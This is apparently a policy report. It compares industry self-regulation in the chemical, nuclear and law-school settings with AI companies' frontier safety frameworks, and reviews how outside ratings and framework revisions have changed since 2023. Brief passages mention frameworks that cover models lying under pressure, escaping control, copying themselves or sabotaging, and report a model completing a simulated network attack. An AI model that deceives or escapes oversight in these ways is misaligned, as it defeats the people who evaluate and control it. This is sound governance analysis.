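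King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A dirty company could join to look respectable and then had little reason to make an effort. They also call the code a "smoke screen", because companies that would have responded differently to public pressure now looked alike. Membership does seem to have protected reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident harmed other companies less after the industry set up the program.

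Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, think King and Lenox's results are hard to interpret. Companies that expected trouble cutting pollution may have joined the program to learn from others. If so, the program didn't cause their slow progress. Some of the data are also poor. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

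Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for plants that became members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. For example, regulators in New Jersey might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining the program would then cost Dow less, and if it joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too. Using cases like this, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. The estimate could be wrong if companies moved dirty production from the plants under pressure to their other plants. But researchers using two quite different methods have now found no evidence that the program reduced pollution.

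### Fewer accidents under the same code

Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that it prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69% reduction. They found no earlier study of whether self-regulation affects industrial accidents.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimated reduction dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a worthwhile cut of roughly 30% in members' accidents. Slides for their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, show that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The larger estimate therefore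 depends on a model's prediction that members would otherwise have had far more accidents than they did.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to the costs and benefits for the company. Preventing accidents lowers liability and insurance costs, and a company can prevent some accidents just by getting senior managers to pay attention. The program gave chief executives reasons to pay attention. They had to sign the annual safety reports, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading companies pressured those whose companies weren't following the codes. Cutting emissions, however, usually requires new equipment, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals.

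Peer pressure may therefore be enough when the company itself benefits from the improvement. For instance, an AI company has a strong commercial interest in protecting its model weights, because a thief could use them to compete with it. It has much less interest in a filter that annoys its customers and mainly protects other people.

### What outside auditors changed

King and Lenox hoped that outside verification would make the program effective. By 2002 the industry was already citing reforms, including "a modernized management system" that replaced the old codes and a new security program with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

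Independent certification of the whole program followed in 2005. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), accredited auditors visited each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors checked that the company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but they did not require any particular level of emissions.

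Certification seems to have made little difference. In the final version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, 821 plants in all, from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

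These results don't rule out a modest benefit, and certification may have come too late to matter much. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things. The auditors also checked management systems, which was the wrong thing to check if the aim was to reduce pollution. In what is known as means–ends decoupling, a company can hold every meeting and file every report the system requires while its plants emit as much as before.

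Certification of this kind can be useful. The new audits copied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also sets no emission levels. Vidovic and colleagues cite the two studies they consider most systematic, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But ISO 14001 certification is voluntary, so the plants that obtain it may already be more committed to cutting pollution.

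Third-party audits continue at nearly 1,200 member facilities, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), which also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. We would need to compare that cut with the change at similar plants outside the program to know whether the program deserves any credit. King and Lenox's results for non-members show how much this comparison can matter.

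### Law schools and the numbers that count

The chemical codes required too little to change emissions. Law school rankings did change what schools do, but some of the changes had nothing to do with better teaching.

U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools on measures such as grades, reputation and scores on the LSAT, the entrance test. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than 200 admissions officers, deans and others for their book *Engines of Anxiety*. According to Higher Ed Dive, they found that schools valued high LSAT scores above everything else in an application. The scores counted for 12.5% of a school's rank and also influenced the reputation survey, which counted for another 25%. This focus on scores led schools to admit fewer Black and Latino students and give more financial aid to wealthier applicants who didn't need it.

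Some schools used formulas to find the mix of applicants that would produce the scores and grades they wanted. Others promoted their professors' achievements to the people who would fill in the reputation survey. Many also took more transfer students in the second year, because the ranking counted only the scores and grades of students who entered in the first year.

Suppose five applicants have scores of 155, 158, 162, 164 and 166. If the school admits all five, its median is 162. If it rejects the two lowest scorers and lets them transfer in a year later, its median is 164. The same five people graduate either way, but two of them spend a year somewhere else first.

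The interviews are better evidence of how schools respond to a ranking than of how much they respond. Some schools would have favored high test scores anyway, and a school that attracts stronger students may also teach them better. But the transfers are hard to explain without the ranking, since a low score matters as much to a student's prospects in the second year as in the first.

Better auditing wouldn't solve this problem, because an auditor who checked the school's figures would find that the median really was 164. To fix it, the ranking would have to count transfer students too, and schools would then look for whatever else it left out. For AI companies, a similar omission might be models used internally but never released. If graders examined only released models, a company could improve its score by testing those thoroughly and neglecting the internal ones.

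### Publishing the harmless figures

A company can also mislead people by publishing many true figures about its minor effects on the environment and leaving out the serious effects. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) calls this selective disclosure.

They measured it in 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. An earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, explains the calculation:

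selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of environmental damage those indicators cover

In their example, a railroad company causes 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22 of them. Those 22 make up 81% of the indicators but only 51% of the damage, and the five it left out cause the other 49%. Its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published only its most damaging figures would have a negative score.

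The worst polluters disclosed less selectively than cleaner companies. A company that caused one standard deviation more damage scored about 0.1 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel think this is because heavy polluters attract more scrutiny, so regulators or campaigners are more likely to expose a misleading report.

The evidence on countries supports this explanation. Having more environmental groups in a company's home country made no clear difference to selective disclosure on average, but reduced it among the most damaging companies. The same was true of strong civil liberties and political rights. Campaigners have limited time and tend to target companies that already look bad, so a cleaner company may be able to mislead people even in a country with many campaigners.

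Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange also disclosed less selectively, with an average score of −0.106 compared with −0.051 for other companies. The researchers attribute this to stricter expectations of openness abroad, which managers then also apply to matters the exchange doesn't regulate. But both averages are below zero, which means that companies in both groups typically disclosed a larger share of their damage than of their indicators, the opposite of greenwashing.

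The finding about heavy polluters needs some caution too. Trucost, a research firm, estimated the damage largely from each company's revenue in different industries, so the figures don't fully capture how well a company runs its plants. In some dirty industries, a single pollutant also causes most of the damage, so a steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score for selective disclosure even though it discloses almost nothing else. The researchers adjusted for industry and company size, but the measure could still make heavy polluters look somewhat more honest than they are.

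The calculation is a useful model for grading AI companies on openness. An index that gives one point for each disclosure would reward the railroad company for its 22 minor figures. Weighting each disclosure by the risk it concerns would reduce that reward, but nobody has estimates of AI risks as good as those for pollution.

### When raters disagree

The railroad company also shows how honest raters can disagree even when they use the same accurate data. A rater who counted indicators would give it 81%, while one who weighted them by damage would give it 51%. Suppose a competitor publishes 10 of its 27 indicators, but those 10 cover 80% of its damage. The first rater would put the railroad company ahead, 81% to 37%, and the second would put the competitor ahead, 80% to 51%.

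Raters don't even start from the same indicators. Marquis and Toffel observe that most agencies that rate companies' environmental and social conduct concentrate on a selection of indicators that reflects the agency's culture, its ideology and its need to stand out from competitors. A rater has little to sell if its ratings match everybody else's. Competition could therefore keep raters' standards different, even while each rater encourages the companies it rates to become more alike.

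Disagreement weakens the incentive to meet any one standard. If raters have equal influence, a company's gain from improving on one criterion is roughly:

gain per point = value of one point of overall score × average weight that raters give the criterion

Suppose a point of overall score is worth $10 million to an AI company, and improving its testing score by one point costs $4 million. If the only rater gives testing a weight of 60%, the improvement is worth $6 million, so the company makes it. If two more raters appear and give testing weights of 20% and 10%, the average weight falls to 30%. The improvement is then worth only $3 million, so the company doesn't make it.

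When several raters grade a company, it can also choose which grade to advertise. Suppose a company deserves 50, and three raters are each equally likely to give it 40, 50 or 60, independently of one another. On average, the mean of the three grades will be 50, but the highest will be almost 57. Customers who see only the grade on the company's website will think too highly of the company.

But disagreement also protects against gaming, for the same reason that it weakens incentives. The law schools' transfer trick was worthwhile because one ranking dominated the field. A school that faced three equally influential rankings, only one of which ignored transfer students, would gain a third as much from it. Likewise, if graders of AI companies agree on one set of criteria, companies will have a stronger reason both to satisfy those criteria and to exploit their gaps. A single standard is therefore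 most attractive when its criteria are hard to satisfy without real improvement.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

The American nuclear power industry went much further than the chemical industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends inspectors into members' plants and rates each one. Because of these inspections, a company can't earn a good rating with a well-written policy alone. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the ratings affect what a company pays for insurance. This makes a bad rating hard for a chief executive to ignore.

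According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees studied the institute in detail and concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They point out that the institute had several advantages the chemical industry lacked. There were fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business. The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, the institute showed the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

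This arrangement makes up for a weakness of any industry body, which is that its members may be unwilling to punish one another and antitrust law may not let them. But an industry body can often learn more about a plant than a regulator can, because its inspectors do the same work as the people they inspect and companies may speak more openly in confidence. The institute could keep most of its findings private and still threaten to report a stubborn company to the regulator, which could close its plant.

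The evidence that the institute reduced risk is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution. King and Lenox could compare about 130 Responsible Care members with well over a thousand non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly all companies usually adopt a program at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The nuclear industry also had a powerful regulator throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from peer inspection. Rees's conclusion is plausible, but it is based on a close study of how one industry worked rather than on a measured effect.

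### What makes a comparison change conduct

Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, lists what successful programs tend to share. They rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and they often use third parties to check it. They also give members a forum in which to revise the rules. The later research on Responsible Care suggests that third-party checks do little by themselves, and that a program can sometimes work without penalties. Both findings make sense if a company improves when:

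its own benefit + (chance of detection × penalty) > cost

If a safeguard costs $3 million and prevents accidents that would cost the company $5 million, the company has reason to install it even if nobody would punish it for refusing. Attention from other chief executives may be enough to get it to act, as with the accidents at chemical plants.

Now suppose the safeguard mostly protects other people and is worth only $1 million to the company. With a penalty of $10 million and a 10% chance of detection, the left side comes to $2 million, so the company doesn't add the safeguard. An auditor who checks only the company's procedures leaves the chance of detection at 10%. An inspector who looks for the safeguard itself might raise it to 50%, which would bring the left side to $6 million. But if nobody is willing to impose the penalty, even perfect detection won't change the company's decision.

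The same calculation also explains how the law schools behaved. They had a lot to gain from a better rank, and the ranking reflected a higher median but not how a school had achieved it. In that situation a large reward encourages anything that raises the number, so the stakes should be high only where the measure is hard to game.

Many safeguards against severe AI risks mostly protect other people. An industry body could send experts from one AI company to inspect another's safeguards, and they would see far more than a grader who reads published documents. But to have the nuclear institute's influence, the industry body would also need a regulator that could act on what the experts found. The fines in California's law are a much smaller threat than closing a plant.

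## What frontier safety frameworks have in common and where they differ

A nuclear inspector can walk through a plant, but graders of AI companies mostly have to work from what the companies publish. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and on the surface the documents looked much alike. In December 2025 METR counted how many of the twelve contained each of its nine common elements:

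| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
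| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Together, the twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements (nine per framework), or 82%. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine. The chipmaker NVIDIA, the South Korean internet company Naver and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, account for 13 of the 19 missing elements.

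The three elements found in every framework are among the easiest to write. A company can promise to update its policy without knowing anything about the dangers of its models, and any company that sells a chatbot already has some safeguards. Fewer companies included conditions that might delay a product or tests that take a lot of work. This fits the idea that companies adopt the standard elements and leave out the demanding ones. But some companies that left these out, such as the coding startup Magic, had not yet built a frontier model and planned to start intensive testing only when they came close.

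The count may also make the documents look more alike than they are. METR first described these elements in August 2024, when it had only three policies to study, so the count measures how many later companies covered the topics in those policies and leaves out anything new. NVIDIA, for instance, has only five of the nine elements, but it commits to regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, and METR has no heading for such drills.

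The count records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. METR's *Published company policies* states that listing a document does not endorse its substance. Companies with the same tick can make different commitments about when to test. Anthropic promised to reconsider whether a full assessment was needed whenever a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 100% for the frequency of its tests. METR gives OpenAI, Meta and Amazon the same tick, but Stelling and colleagues gave them 0% because they tie their tests to events such as a new release rather than a regular schedule.

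The December 2025 count appears to be METR's latest, and half of it is out of date. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists newer frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. SaferAI's scores are also based on the frameworks roughly as they stood at the end of 2025.

### Which dangers the frameworks cover

Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's list cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks in some form. The frameworks differ more on other dangers. Six treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right, while Meta considers it only as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities. Five cover models that act autonomously or escape human control. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list the manipulation of people.

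Cohere's framework is the most unusual. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It leaves out the risk of models copying themselves because, Cohere says, studies of such risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Most other companies don't explain their omissions.

According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta both say they choose risks by asking whether each one is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. This shared test is better evidence of borrowing than a shared concern about biological weapons, because two companies are much less likely to arrive at the same five criteria independently. Both could still have taken the test from somebody else.

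The frameworks also have similar gaps. No company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk nobody has yet identified. All twelve scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, and companies that addressed the subject mostly described research they hoped to do.

### Similar thresholds at different heights

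Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that help relatively unskilled people make biological weapons. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic's covered models that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's required "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Google DeepMind's referred to "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues call this agreement "only textual". Anthropic said in April 2026 that its current wording made it hard to be confident whether a model had passed the threshold.

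The frameworks differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Amazon asks what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search.

Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of producing a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021. With today's tools, including AI models already on the market, the chance is 4%, and a new model raises it to 5%. That is five times the 2021 figure but only a quarter more than today's. OpenAI compares new models with the tools of 2021 and Amazon compares them with today's, so OpenAI might have to add safeguards to a model that Amazon could release without them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that if companies keep comparing new models with existing ones, they may come to accept a growing danger as normal.

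The companies have also reached different conclusions about their own models. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold in May 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had crossed the "High" threshold but treated it that way as a precaution. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may have been less dangerous, or Google DeepMind may have set a higher threshold or used different tests. This is hard to determine from company reports. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review that found no company's model report met a standard set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests.

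The differences are easier to see in the thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach Anthropic's lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. It would reach Google DeepMind's threshold for automation if it could replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Amazon's threshold required a model to fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models. A model could reach Anthropic's threshold long before either of the others, yet all three companies get the same tick for having capability thresholds.

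Two models announced in April 2026 showed the practical effect of such differences. Anterola and colleagues compare the models' performance on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for cybersecurity, added safeguards and set up a program of trusted access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy no longer mentioned cyberattacks as a category, so the result triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic could still add safeguards voluntarily.

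### Similar promises in weaker words

Zhu ranks the verbs companies use in their commitments. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are the strongest, along with plain statements of what the company does. "Intend to", "aim to" and "expect to" come next, followed by "may", "could" and "consider". Recommendations are the weakest.

Three companies' promises to tell the authorities about a dangerous model or event fall on three different levels of this scale. The last column gives SaferAI's score for the company's commitments on sharing information in general, so it reflects more than the clause quoted:

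| Company | Wording | When it applies | Score for sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "will notify" | A model needs more than Anthropic's baseline protections | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | "aim to share" | A model has reached a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | 50% |
| xAI | "may notify" | xAI learns of an imminent, significantly harmful event and decides that notice is warranted | 25% |

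METR quotes all three passages under accountability. It matters how firmly each passage commits the company, but also when the commitment applies. If xAI changed "may" to "will", it would still notify the authorities only when a disaster was close, while Anthropic's promise could apply before anybody had misused the model.

Firm and precise wording can also set a low standard. Under xAI's framework, a model can be released only if it lies less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. xAI is stricter about dangerous biology and chemistry questions, requiring that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20. That limit is measurable, so Stelling and colleagues seem too harsh on xAI when they say that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse.

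Companies keep the most discretion over the decisions that would cost them most. Most frameworks describe pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and they usually leave the final decision to senior executives. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards are in place. Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility may be sensible while nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it makes a company's decisions harder to predict or challenge.

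Specialists can disagree about whether a company has promised to pause. METR credits Google DeepMind with conditions for halting both deployment and development, but the passage it quotes gives examples of when the company would consider a risk acceptable and continue. The reader has to infer that it would otherwise stop. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 10% for its policy on pausing. They gave xAI 50%, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, although xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and METR doesn't credit it with any condition for halting development. Such disagreements will make it hard to establish whether a company has broken a promise.

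### How much companies could borrow from each other

The same twelve documents look much weaker in SaferAI's scoring than in METR's count. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The six frameworks that contain all nine of METR's elements scored between 18% and 34%, yet a count of elements would rate them equally.

The peer ceiling, which combines the best provision from any company on each criterion, was 54%, three times the median. It exceeds the average most when companies are good at different things. For example, if two companies both score 50 on each of two equally weighted criteria, the ceiling is 50. If one instead scores 80 and 20 and the other 20 and 80, each still averages 50, but the ceiling is 80.

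The four dimensions differ considerably:

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Ceiling minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because other industries have already worked out what to do. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so an AI company could copy these arrangements if it wanted to. On this reading, risk analysis is weak partly because nobody has an equally well-tested way to estimate how much a new AI model adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

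Scores within the dimension on treating risks support this explanation. The ceiling is 74% for security against theft or escape of a model, where companies can draw on ordinary cybersecurity, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. But experience elsewhere in a company doesn't guarantee a good framework. Microsoft and Amazon have run large businesses for decades but scored 25% and 21% for governance, below Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind scored 12%. These companies may have left their existing arrangements out of their frameworks, or those arrangements may not suit frontier AI. A simpler reason for the gap may be that an independent risk officer or auditor can get in the way of the executives who approve the framework.

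Companies outside the leading five have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Eight of those 16 concern governance, although only 20 of the 65 do. G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers, while nine of the twelve companies scored 0%. Microsoft did best at naming the executives responsible for particular risks. Outside governance, Amazon described its security measures best, as you might expect from a company that sells cloud computing.

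The number 16 makes these companies look a little better than they are. On three of the criteria, the best score was only 10%. G42 alone has the top score on three others, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. But removing G42 would lower the peer ceiling by less than two points under SaferAI's weights.

G42 may have committed to yearly external audits of its compliance because it faces less pressure to keep its promises. Amazon may have described its encryption because it has experience that AI developers lack. The scores don't show whether either explanation is right.

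### What the unused provisions suggest

A company that matched the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. The highest actual score was 20 points lower, and two-thirds of the companies scored 20% or less. This suggests that comparison had not yet made the best provisions the minimum for everyone, but that process may have been just starting. The oldest framework was little more than two years old, and several companies had published theirs less than a year before. Finding out whether standards were rising or falling would require comparing successive versions of the frameworks.

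A score of 54% is also a somewhat unfair target. Anthropic has an executive who oversees its policy (75%) but scored only 10% for an advisory committee on risk. OpenAI has such a committee (90%) but no risk officer (0%). A company might reasonably decide that one of the two is enough, but the peer ceiling includes high scores for both. The ceiling also uses the highest of twelve judgements on each criterion, so grading one company too generously can raise it, while grading another equally harshly usually doesn't lower it.

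The evidence for imitation is mixed. The frameworks share headings, risk areas and omissions, which fits the view that companies have settled on a common form, whatever the cause. But DiMaggio and Powell's theory is about organizational structure, and that is where the frameworks differ most. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, the widest range of the four dimensions.

The low scores also fit poorly with the view that companies mainly copy wording to look good. A company could score roughly three times the median by combining its competitors' best paragraphs, without changing anything about its models, but none had done so. Perhaps few companies cared about this grade, or perhaps they expected someone to hold them to what they wrote, as California can now do with fines. If a company in a later round of scoring borrowed its competitors' strongest paragraphs without changing its practice,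 that would be much better evidence for the copying view than anything in the first round.

A company that promises little and does little has no gap between text and practice, so vague wording alone isn't evidence of one. Stelling and colleagues caution that, because they took each document at face value, they may have underrated companies that do more than they write and overrated those that do less.

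The security scores show how large the error could be. Amazon described its protections in nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards, and scored 74%. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", gave no details and scored 0%. Both companies would get these scores whether xAI's model weights were far easier to steal than Amazon's or almost as hard to steal.

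## Whether commitments have strengthened or weakened since 2023

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times since December 2024, and most of those companies have revised their safety frameworks in that time. The leading companies' grades rose during 2025 and then stalled. Newer frameworks cover more dangers and commit companies to more public reporting, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause.

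### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The first edition's grades in the table come from the United Nations University article *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*. The later editions' grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The numbers are averages on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4.

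| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D− | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

OpenAI's latest grade fell from a C+ to a C after its score dropped by only 0.03, to just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. One passage of the July 2026 index still lists OpenAI at C+, but the grade table lists a C, which matches the score. Anthropic has fallen short of a B− by no more than 0.06 three times in a row.

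Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is also little evidence of change at Meta. It would have come fourth in July 2026 even with its December score, because the scores of the two companies that had been just ahead of it, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), both fell below 1. xAI's drop from fourth to seventh is more serious. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and one saw "gaping holes" in its testing, which included no data on automated AI research. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey.

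Seven companies appear in each of the last three editions, and their scores show whether the field as a whole is improving:

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Median | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Spread | 2.27 | 1.65 | 2.19 |

The best score has hardly changed in a year. The spread in companies' scores shrank by about a quarter in late 2025, as Z.ai and DeepSeek improved, then returned almost to its earlier width when they and xAI declined. The scores therefore don't show a ratchet, in which companies keep their gains, or convergence on a common middle.

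The grades for Risk Assessment, which mostly concern tests that companies actually ran, are a little more encouraging:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D− |
| Z.ai | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |

Four of the seven companies have a better grade than a year earlier and none has a worse one, though five have a lower grade than in December. The reviewers noted more testing at Meta, both by the company and by outsiders. But they found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that was graded. Such a trial is a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm, so it is among the best evidence a company could provide.

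Changes in method explain little of the latest change in grades. The institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on safety incidents and military use, in the Current Harms domain. OpenAI's grade in that domain rose, so the new indicators can't be why its overall grade fell. xAI already had an F there, which means a score below 0.7, and the domain counts for a sixth of the total, so it could account for at most about 0.12 points of xAI's 0.52-point fall. The grading panel gained one member, Robert Trager of Oxford, and otherwise stayed much the same. For the first time, the institute showed the graders what American state laws require of AI companies, which may have made them less impressed by practices that had become compulsory.

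Some of the changes in grades are probably noise. xAI's grade for its safety framework fell from D+ to D between December and July, although the version the institute assessed in July dated from the previous August, before the December grade. A one-step change in a single domain therefore needn't mean that a company did anything differently.

The graders are also stricter than many people would be. Axios notes that several of them, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards. Both points affect the level of the grades more than their direction, because a panel with nearly the same members should be about equally strict each time.

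### Have companies become less open?

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025. The index's method changed both times, so the scores may not reflect a sharp reversal in transparency.

New indicators alone could produce a fall of this size. If companies still scored 58% on the half of the indicators that stayed the same, but only 22% on the new half, the average would drop to 40% even if nobody had withdrawn any information. However, some companies did become less open.

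The AI Safety Index is better evidence because it used the same ten indicators for Information Sharing in December 2025 and July 2026. Of the eight companies in both editions, six got a lower grade. Anthropic fell from A− to B+, OpenAI from B to B−, and xAI from C to D. Google DeepMind and Meta improved. Several of the indicators concern lobbying and public pledges rather than technical disclosure, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company published less. Still, the lower grades suggest that the decline in the Transparency Index wasn't due only to changes in its indicators.

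### What the revised frameworks added and removed

Later frameworks generally cover more. In 2025, Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0, which added manipulation of people as a risk and covered misaligned models and models used inside the company in more detail. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. But OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped tracking persuasion as a danger.

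Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 with a document called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version:

- covers the loss of human control over a model
- promises a public report on the risks of each new frontier model
- promises a description of how Meta intends its models to behave, including whether they accept being shut down
- makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for approving releases
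- protects employees who report in good faith that the company has broken the framework

Meta's new framework also uses test-suite scores to decide when a model might pose a high risk of cyberattacks. It discloses no such scores for chemical and biological weapons, and the reviewers complained that the framework narrows what counts as a risk.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and replaced it in August. The August version has numerical limits on lying and on answering dangerous questions, which makes it look unusually strict. But the limits aren't tied to particular safeguards, and xAI says that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The reviewers concluded that the thresholds were "effectively non-binding". A company can therefore make a framework more precise without giving up any discretion.

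Companies' commitments to pause have weakened. The reviewers judge that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta has backed away from its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors release. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, is the clearest case because Anthropic explained at length what it was removing.

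### What Anthropic changed

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the necessary safety procedures fell behind. GovAI compares the old and new policies in detail. The main differences are:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
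|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the safeguards for the next level aren't ready | No such commitment |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for the next two levels | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No such case, and a single, higher threshold |
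| Types of risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated research | Drops radiological and nuclear weapons; adds sabotage by a model |
| Reports | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Goals | Required safeguards | Also a public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Competitors' better safeguards | No commitment | Make a significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

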